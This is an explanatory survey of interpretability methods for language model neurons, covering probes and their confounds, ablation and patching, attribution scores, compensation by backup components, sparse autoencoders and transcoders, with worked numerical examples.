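They expected features of a whole passage, such as its language, to be the best candidates for dedicated neurons. To find these neurons, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and used the averages to predict, for example, whether the text was French. They found single neurons for French text, Go code and US patent documents. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use the same word.

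An average over a passage can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so the researchers also examined activations on individual tokens. They then set single neurons to zero throughout the text. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed it on other languages. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These results show that the models used these neurons, though each had little effect in the largest model.

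The researchers call these neurons "seemingly" monosemantic, meaning they appear to respond to only one feature. They stress that monosemanticity is extremely hard to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stopped firing inside comments. It isn't obvious whether such cases are exceptions or part of the feature. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would never include it.

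A high F1 score doesn't rule out such other uses. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of French tokens and 0.1% of all others. On a test set that is half French, its F1 score is about 0.97. But if only one token in a thousand is French in ordinary text, about half of the neuron's activations occur outside French. Similarly, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles.

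Probes for compound words show even more clearly that a probe with k = 1 can score almost perfectly on a shared neuron. The researchers compared phrases such as "social security" with phrases that shared only one of the two words, and found many neurons in early layers that separated them almost perfectly. In a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases, none of which had been in the probe's test. Adding the activations of three "social security" neurons separated the phrase from nearly everything else. Single neurons still predicted the compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so they were better units than arbitrary directions.

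Not every broad, useful distinction had a dedicated neuron. Probes for telling true factual statements from false ones performed poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even these large probes detected something like how unexpected a word was, rather than whether the statement was false.

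### What later work changed

A neuron can distinguish two conditions before the model depends on it. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) followed a German context neuron through the training of a Pythia model. The neuron appeared early, when the model could already predict many German three-token sequences, and removing it at that stage barely affected these predictions. Over the rest of the period studied, the increase in loss on German text from removing the neuron grew from 0.4% to more than 10%.

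Researchers have also compared neurons with learned alternatives on a much broader set of tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found that probes on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat ordinary probes on the model's activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same tasks to compare neurons with the features of *transcoders*, which are learned sparse approximations of an MLP block's computation. Neurons matched or beat the transcoder in every comparison, across eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Like the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced, this result suggests that neurons are more useful units than researchers had assumed. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski also show that a probe can score highly even when none of the selected neurons is specific to the feature.

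They also found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by the inputs that activated them most strongly, but did noticeably worse when inputs were sampled from the whole range of activations. This makes the caution about monosemanticity more precise, because a neuron may mark one condition reliably when it is strongly active and respond to other things when it is weakly active. A single d value averages over strong and weak activations, so it can hide this difference.

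### When the prompts differ in more than the task

All of these measures compare two sets of prompts, and none of them can tell which difference between the sets a neuron responds to.

Questions that require reasoning tend to be longer than questions that ask for a fact. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work by Voita and colleagues that found neurons that fire only at certain positions in a text. If the factual prompts end at token 15 and the reasoning prompts at token 60, such a neuron could separate them perfectly at the final token. The best control is to match the lengths and confirm that a classifier given only the length performs at chance.

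A test that finds no significant difference in length is weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which probes for the level of thinking a question requires, relies partly on such a test, with p = 0.053. A result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold is poor evidence that the lengths are equal.

If matching isn't possible, the researcher can group prompts of similar length and shuffle the condition labels within each group. Any relation between length and condition survives the shuffling, so only a score above that of the shuffled data points to something else. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used this method to control for word length, frequency and several other properties in a study of word categories. With B shuffles, the p-value is

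p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

Twenty shuffles are enough to reach 1/21, or just under 5%.

**Vocabulary.** *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect harmful requests. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained threatening words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A neuron that responds to the word "continent" could similarly be mistaken for a reasoning neuron.

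Randomly shuffling the prompt labels does not catch a difference in vocabulary between conditions, because it also breaks the link between condition and vocabulary. Comparing the results with guessing does not catch it either, because a network can pass on information about words without processing it usefully. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at recognising positive reviews, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

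A better baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. In the study of cognitive levels, such classifiers beat chance, so the wording revealed part of the answer. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing prompts whose wording suggests the wrong condition. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes for the capabilities that a request calls for. On 220 misleading requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the property that the wording disguised about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers. Researchers can also keep the training set's words or phrases out of the test set, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) did, so that memorising them doesn't help.

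**Source.** A researcher might take recall questions from a trivia collection and reasoning questions from a mathematics test. These sources differ in topic, style and formatting, and a model can have a neuron that identifies where a text comes from, such as the patent neuron in Pythia. The control is to train the probe on one pair of sources and test it on another. Only the accuracy that remains on the second pair is evidence for a general signal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. The probes still detected ungrammatical sentences, but probes tested on the phenomenon they were trained on were on average 14% more accurate at the critical words and about 7% more accurate at the end of the sentence.

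Testing neurons on the same prompts used to select them overstates how selective they are. Suppose we record all 458,752 neurons on 20 prompts per condition, and none of them carries the contrast. If their noise is independent, the most selective neuron will typically have a d of about 1.8 by chance. It would classify about 80% of those 40 prompts correctly, but only 50% of new ones. A probe trained on all the neurons overfits even more easily, since with more neurons than prompts it can usually fit any labels perfectly.

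The researcher therefore has to choose neurons, layers and settings without looking at the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues select features on the training data, choose between methods on validation data and report the result on a separate test set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features again within every training fold and removes duplicate texts, including test texts that also appear in training. Gurnee and colleagues also use separate test data, but they report the best layer's score for each feature. If they chose that layer by its test score, the reported values are slightly too high.

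Prompts built from the same template should also all go into either the training set or the test set. If fifty questions differ only in the name of a state, a random split puts nearly the same question in both sets.

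## What do ablation and patching add?

A neuron's activation can distinguish recall from reasoning perfectly without affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses a neuron, researchers change its activation during a run and measure how the output changes. In *ablation*, they replace the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. In *activation patching*, they replace it with the neuron's activation on a chosen input that differs from the original in one relevant respect and has a different correct answer. The two inputs form a *minimal pair*.

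### Patching one neuron

A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use pairs like this one. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and saves the activations, then repeats the run on the first input while giving one neuron the activation it had on the second. A metric M summarises the output, for example the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and hᵢ the activation of neuron i, then

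effect of neuron i = M(x, with hᵢ set to hᵢ(x′)) − M(x)

If M falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2, so the neuron's activation supplied much of the preference for "are".

The effect of a patch depends on its direction. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce "are". If we start from the "keys" sentence and give one neuron its "key" value, the answer stays the same, because the other neuron is enough to produce "are". But if we start from the "key" sentence and give one neuron its "keys" value, the answer changes to "are". If the model needs both neurons to produce "are", the first patch changes the answer and the second doesn't.

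Each neuron also needs its own run. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 458,752 runs for a single pair.

### Estimating every effect at once

*Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

scoreᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) × ∂M/∂hᵢ

The derivative measures how strongly M responds to a small change in the neuron's activation on the original input. One run on each input and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron. A neuron gets a large score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that activation.

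The estimate is wrong if the derivative at the starting point differs from the average slope over the whole step. Suppose M = 2 × min(h, 1), so M rises with the neuron's activation h until h reaches 1 and is flat after that. If h is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers M by 2. But the derivative at h = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the derivative over n points between the two inputs. They score connections between components, but the formula also works for single neurons:

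scoreᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) × (1/n) Σₖ ∂M/∂hᵢ, with the derivative taken at z′ + (k/n)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, n

Here z and z′ are the vectors for the tokens of the two inputs. If the activation in our example moves evenly from 0 to 3, the derivative is 2 for the first third of the path and 0 afterward. The average is 2/3 and the score is −2, which is correct. With five points, the number Hanna and colleagues chose, only the first falls where the derivative is 2, so the score is −1.2. Even many points don't guarantee the correct score in a real model, because all the other neurons change along the path too.

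*Relevance patching*, which Rezaei Jafari (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, uses a single backward pass but computes a different derivative:

scoreᵢ = (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)) × ∂M_rep/∂hᵢ

M_rep is the metric computed on a replacement model, which gives the same output as the original model on the given input but treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants. For example, the nonlinearity in Llama models is SiLU(u) = u × σ(u), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. SiLU reaches its minimum at about u = −1.28, so its ordinary derivative there is about zero. RelP holds σ(u) fixed, which gives a derivative of about 0.22. It also treats attention weights and the scale of each normalisation step as constants, and it halves the derivatives at the product inside a gated MLP. Without the halving, each factor of a product uv would be credited with the whole product.

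In one test on GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari found that RelP scores for MLP outputs correlated with activation patching results at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons, which took one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out a neuron's effect on where later attention heads look.

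The choice of method strongly affects which neurons a study finds. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used both EAP-IG and RelP to select neurons for six tasks in five models. On average, only 16% of the neurons that at least one method selected for a task were selected by both. High-scoring neurons are therefore only candidates, and the researcher still has to ablate them.

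### Criteria for a task's neurons

A *circuit* is a set of units that a study has found to be causally important for a behaviour. Researchers use several criteria to judge how good a circuit is.

A circuit shows *necessity* if removing it harms the task. Removing any large set of neurons may do some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a control set of the same size, chosen at random from the units outside it:

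necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 80% with the control set removed and 44% with the circuit removed. Necessity is then (80 − 44) / 90, or 0.4. Without the control comparison, a researcher would attribute the full 46-point loss to the circuit, although removing any set of that size lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

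*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit can do the task by itself, and *completeness* asks how much of the task the model can still do without it. Arora and colleagues define them as

faithfulness = (M(circuit only) − M(none)) / (M(whole model) − M(none))

completeness = (M(all but the circuit) − M(none)) / (M(whole model) − M(none))

M(none) is the metric after ablating every unit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. If M is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit ablated, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 3 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.75. In this example the circuit can do the task, but the neurons outside it can do most of it too.

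These three criteria involve only one task. *Specificity* is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Li and Subramani measure it as

specificity gap for task A = drop in A without A's circuit − average drop in A without another task's circuit

*Consistency* is how far the same units recur across examples of a task. Li and Subramani select the most important units for each example, then calculate what share of them appears in at least, say, half of the other selections. If only 50 of the 1,000 most important neurons for one sum recur this often, the share is 5%. A neuron that signals a condition such as reasoning should recur on nearly every example, whatever the topic. But units can recur without being necessary. In the same study, the selections for evaluating logical expressions contained largely the same attention heads and MLP blocks,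 yet removing these did little more harm than removing a random set.

### The double dissociation

Suppose removing some neurons lowers accuracy on reasoning but not on recall. The model may need these neurons specifically for reasoning, or reasoning may be the more fragile task, which any damage would hurt first. Finding another set of neurons whose removal harms only recall would rule out the fragility explanation, because if reasoning were merely more fragile, any damage that harmed recall would also harm reasoning. This pair of results is called a *double dissociation*.

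The invented accuracies below show what different arrangements would produce. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on recall and then on reasoning.

| Neurons removed | Dedicated | Shared | Redundant | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 |
| Recall set | 50 / 79 | 50 / 44 | 89 / 79 | 82 / 45 |
| Reasoning set | 88 / 42 | 53 / 42 | 89 / 78 | 81 / 43 |
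| Random set of the same size | 89 / 79 | 89 / 79 | 90 / 79 | 82 / 44 |

Only dedicated neurons produce the double dissociation here. Their specificity gap for recall is 40 − 2 = 38 points, compared with 40 − 37 = 3 points for shared neurons. Both kinds pass the test of necessity, so that test can't distinguish them.

When other neurons can perform the same function, removing either set has almost no effect. This doesn't show that the sets are irrelevant, and telling whether they are dedicated or shared would require removing the backup neurons as well.

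In the last column, removing the reasoning set lowers accuracy by 37 points on reasoning and only 9 on recall. Removing the random set lowers it nearly as much, so the drop is little evidence of specific damage. The difference between the tasks can arise because accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer scores highest. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 5 points of score on recall questions and by 1 point on reasoning questions. An ablation that reduces both leads by 2 points leaves recall accuracy unchanged but makes the reasoning answers wrong. Reporting the lead as well as the accuracy would show that both tasks lost the same amount in this example.

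A double dissociation compares only two conditions, so it can't show what else the neurons do. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each task's neurons on 46 tasks and found much larger losses on related tasks than on unrelated ones. They also read the models' output after ablation, which helps distinguish a wrong conclusion from a general loss of fluency.

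### What should replace the activation?

The replacement value matters especially for a contrast. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 on recall prompts and 5.4 on reasoning prompts:

| Replacement | Recall prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Mean of the two conditions | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the other condition | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Mean ablation and zero ablation both remove the distinction, because each gives the neuron the same activation on both prompts. But mean ablation changes the activation by only 0.2, while zero ablation changes it by 5 or more and so also removes whatever else the neuron's usual activation contributes. If later layers rely on a value near 5 to produce a well-formed answer, zero ablation will harm both tasks. A researcher might then conclude that the neuron is vital to the distinction, even though removing only the 0.4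 difference between the prompts would barely affect the model's output.

The mean has to come from prompts in the two conditions. If the same neuron averages 1 over ordinary text, replacing its activation with that average changes it by about 4. Using the mean of the two conditions removes the difference between them, but it also removes any variation within each condition, for example from one country to another. To remove only the average difference, a researcher can add 0.2 to the activation on every recall prompt and subtract 0.2 on every reasoning prompt.

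Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For a pair of prompts, let m be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, Δ the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on this one, and v the replacement value. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint and −1 swaps it for the other prompt's value. On the recall prompt above, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and zero ablation is a dose of 2 × 5.2 / 0.4 = 26, far outside the natural range of −1 to 1. Mean ablation can also fall outside this range when a pair has an unusually small contrast, and it reached a dose of 5.1 on some pairs in Ahmad and colleagues' data. Taking the value from a randomly chosen prompt has about an even chance of changing almost nothing, if the prompt is from the same condition, or giving nearly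 a full swap, if it is from the other.

Values far outside the normal range can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zero ablation may break a model even when the removed units are unimportant. Patching sets each neuron to a value it has on some text, but patching many neurons at once can still create a combination that no text would produce.

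The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter. In Gemma 2 2B, the neurons that Li and Subramani selected with EAP-IG had an average necessity of 0.57 under zero ablation and 0.56 under mean ablation. Their means came from other inputs for the same task, so mean ablation left each neuron near its usual level for that task. A neuron that signals the task does so through this level, but the similar results suggest that the level contributed little in the neurons they selected.

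### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance because later components make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a 32-layer model, where later layers partly compensated for removed attention layers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 points higher than "John", and three attention heads help it write "Mary". Removing all three changed this lead by only 0.28 points, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

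To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same result as an irrelevant component on any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model, such as attribution patching.

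Gong and colleagues also used a stricter control than a random set of the same size. Removing a random set may do almost no damage, which makes nearly any circuit look special by comparison. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real heads in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the backups responded to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

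Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of compensation, based partly on MLP neurons. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose to these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units, including neurons and parts of attention heads, contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

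contribution = a + γλ

In 52 of these units the slope γ was negative, so they opposed the core neurons' signal even in the intact model. Suppose the core neurons add 3 points to the correct answer's lead, and a later unit with a = 0 and γ = −1 subtracts 1. Setting the dose to 0 removes both contributions, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. The drop is smaller only because the later unit has stopped subtracting, though it can look as if the unit is compensating for the lost signal.

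Models show a similar pattern on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. The correction is larger when the previous layer adds more, so weakening a layer should also weaken the next layer's correction. This finding concerns whole layers, not single neurons.

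How much compensation works this way is unsettled. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at a single answer position, and their results don't rule out components that become active only after damage. On the two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. Either way, a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't carry a contrast.

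### What a minimal pair cancels

In most of these studies, both prompts in a minimal pair come from the same task. Han and colleagues, for example, compare "86 + 15 =" with "86 + 16 =". Both prompts have the same length and format, so neurons that respond to these properties can't be mistaken for neurons that help with the sum. But both prompts are additions, so the comparison also cancels any signal that marks them as arithmetic.

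Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every addition and 0 on every factual question, and the derivative of M with respect to it is 2. On a pair of additions its score is

(5 − 5) × 2 = 0

The neuron scores zero however strongly the model depends on it. EAP-IG and RelP change the derivative, but they still multiply it by an activation difference of zero. Activation patching replaces 5 with 5, which has no effect. If the second prompt were a factual question, the neuron's activation on it would be 0, and the score would be (0 − 5) × 2 = −10.

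Comparing pairs within a task therefore identifies neurons that help choose between possible answers to that task. The lists for two tasks can have no neurons in common even if no neuron in the model signals which task is in force. A neuron that does signal the task can be missing from both lists, unless its activation also varies with the content of the question. If it is missing, ablating the listed neurons won't reveal it, whichever replacement value the researcher uses.

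A pair of inputs can also cancel out other parts of a task. For multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani created the altered input by reordering the answer options, which changed the correct letter but not the question or the facts. This favours neurons that track the correct option's position. A neuron that supplies the relevant fact equally well in both versions should score close to zero, even if the model can't answer without it.

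Finding a signal for recall or reasoning requires pairs with one question of each kind, such as "On which continent is France?" and "On which continent is the country whose capital is Paris?" Both have the answer "Europe", so a metric that compares two different correct answers won't work. A researcher could instead replace a neuron's activation on the second question with its activation on the first, and check whether the score for "Europe" falls relative to other continents. But these pairs again need controls for length and wording, which are largely unnecessary for pairs within a task.

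## Does the answer depend on the unit of analysis?

Researchers can use probes and ablations to count and test neurons, but neurons are only one way to divide up a layer's activity. If a model spreads each feature over many neurons, a distinction that takes hundreds of neurons to represent might take only one or two units of another kind. Researchers have built such units by training a second network, called a dictionary, on the model's activations. The number of units they find therefore depends partly on how they trained the dictionary.

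### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), and then x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The encoder direction eᵢ determines when unit i is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the unit contributes to the reconstruction x′. The offsets bᵢ and c are also learned. Training minimises

loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ zᵢ |dᵢ|

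The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only a few units are active at once. Researchers usually call these units features, but a unit may not match a property that the model uses. Here, "dictionary feature" means the learned unit.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They hoped that a long enough list of directions would separate the features that overlap in superposition. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active.

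Such a list can make a spread-out contrast look concentrated. Take the layer of four neurons in which a processing condition has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and feature B has the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0). If the condition has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the activations are (1.71, 0.29, 1, 1). We can now remove either the condition's direction or some of the neurons, and read off what remains:

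| Change to the activations | Strength of the condition | Strength of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Remove the condition's direction | 0 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 1.15 | −0.21 |
| Set all four neurons to zero | 0 | 0 |

A perfect SAE would have one dedicated feature for the condition, and removing it would leave B intact. But the condition uses four neurons, and it shares neurons 1 and 2 with B. Removing neuron 1 destroys B's signal and leaves more than half of the condition's. So finding one SAE feature for a contrast shows that a direction carries it, but not how many neurons make up that direction or what else those neurons do.

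### Splitting, absorption and error

Dictionaries can also distort the count in the other direction, by dividing one feature into several. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. This is called *feature splitting*, and it happens more in larger dictionaries. A model might have a single direction for "this requires inference" that a small dictionary captures with one feature. A larger dictionary for the same model might have separate features for inference about geography, inference about people and so on.

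In *feature absorption*, the general feature survives but has gaps. A feature for female names might be active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose p is the direction for female names and c the direction for what is particular to "Lily", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "Lily" the activations are p + c, and a dictionary can reconstruct them perfectly in two ways:

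| Dictionary | Active on "Lily" | Sparsity penalty (in units of λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | p and c, each with strength 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | one feature with direction p + c | √2, or about 1.41 |

An encoder direction of p − c is enough to keep the general feature from activating on "Lily", because (p − c) · (p + c) = 0. Its response to other female names doesn't change. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a pair of features where one occurs only with the other, increasing absorption lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect, as long as the more specific feature occurs at all.

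Absorption could easily mislead a study of recall and reasoning. If a feature for arithmetic absorbs part of a general reasoning feature, the general feature won't activate on sums. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat arithmetic as reasoning, when the missing activation comes from the dictionary.

The dictionary also misses some of the activity. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. A contrast that accounts for 1% of the variance could lie entirely in that remainder. A larger dictionary also doesn't use all of its extra features. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

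### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. If one SAE describes the block's input and another its output, any connection between their features passes through the neurons and their nonlinearity, so the connection's strength depends on what else is active. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives this as the reason for using a transcoder.

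A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the block's input and predicts the block's output. In the version described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the loss is

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. A transcoder is a kind of MLP, usually with many more hidden units than the original MLP but only a few active on each token. Since each unit reads one direction and writes one direction, researchers can trace connections between transcoders without going through the original neurons.

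*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also help predict the outputs of later MLP blocks. If neurons in ten successive layers carried the same contrast, a single cross-layer feature could represent all of them. The count would drop from at least ten neurons to one feature without any change in the model.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

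Researchers adopted these dictionaries partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be far too large. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". They used four types of sentence, including ones with a relative clause between subject and verb. For each type, they scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their mean activation and measured, on 40 other pairs, how strongly the model's output still favored the correct verb form over the wrong one.

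When neurons were scored with integrated gradients, their circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching removed this difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons then had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, meaning that it could do the task almost alone and the rest of the model could hardly do the task without it.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token where it matters. A five-word prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B about 2.3 million neuron-token pairs, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. If some neurons recur at different tokens, the circuit has fewer than 200 distinct neurons. In a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, at "near" and at "cars".

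Neurons again came close to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, Arora and colleagues also compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that the width made little difference to the size of the circuits. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without the altered sentence, multiplying each activation by its derivative. This matters because taking the difference between two sentences cancels any signal they share.

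However, a circuit can be small without being exclusive to its task. The completeness test shows only what happens to agreement without these neurons. Descriptions of the neurons in the 500-unit circuit suggest that many have other uses. One neuron in layer 17 fits the task well, since it activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron at the last noun is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. An automatic description of another neuron links its positive activations to production processes in the chemical industry and its negative ones to French words such as "pourrait" and "va". Automatic descriptions can be wrong, and some may miss what a neuron's activations have in common. Still, the experiment doesn't show that agreement has dedicated neurons.

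Arora and colleagues also compared the two kinds of unit on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used cross-layer transcoders on another model and found six groups of features for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand, and sorted them into the same six groups. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew the six groups in advance and left the other 234 neurons ungrouped.

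### Why the point of measurement changes the count

Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of its neurons. They made this comparison with integrated gradients, before switching to relevance patching. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has fewer output coordinates (4,096) than neurons (14,336), so having more units to choose from doesn't explain the larger circuits.

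The output is m = Vh, where h holds the neurons' activations and V is the down-projection. Let s be the vector of derivatives of the metric M with respect to m. By the chain rule, the derivatives with respect to h are Vᵀs. If the activations differ by Δh between two inputs, and the outputs by Δm = VΔh, then the attribution patching scores add up to

Δh · (Vᵀs) = (VΔh) · s = Δm · s

The left side is the total score over neurons, and the right side is the total over output coordinates. So the block's total score is the same either way, and only how that score is distributed over units differs.

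For example, suppose only one neuron differs between the inputs, by 1, and its column of V is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). If s is (1, −1, 1, −1), the neuron's score is 2, while each of the four output coordinates has a score of 0.5. A circuit therefore needs either one neuron or four output coordinates to account for the same effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates, and each coordinate also mixes the contributions of thousands of other neurons.

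The measured scores fit this explanation. Scores for neurons were more unequal than scores for the output and had more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons accounted for more of the total. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from the privileged basis that the nonlinearity creates. The algebra alone doesn't guarantee that neurons will give the smaller circuit. If a model spread a contrast evenly over its neurons, and their outputs added up on one coordinate of the residual stream, the output would give the smaller one.

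### Transcoder features that match neurons

If transcoders recovered features that the model spread over many neurons, those features should look quite different from single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two using 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To make the comparison, they needed a direction that each neuron reads. A neuron in a gated MLP computes φ(Gᵢ · x)(Wᵢ · x), where Gᵢ and Wᵢ are rows of the block's two input matrices. When the gate Gᵢ · x is large and positive, φ changes it very little, so the neuron roughly multiplies two dot products. Its derivative with respect to x is then about

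(Wᵢ · x) Gᵢ + (Gᵢ · x) Wᵢ

If the two dot products have similar sizes, this points along Wᵢ + Gᵢ when the neuron is positive and along Wᵢ − Gᵢ when it is negative. The neuron writes along column i of V in both cases, with opposite signs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These thresholds are demanding, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,480 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

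Neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of their activity, because they fired more than ten times as often as other features on average. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they were 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. At the same relative depth in Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Averages over each half of the model, with the stricter threshold of 0.7, are lower and vary more. These are the shares of active features for some of the transcoders:

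| Model | First half of the layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser transcoder) | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (narrower transcoder) | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

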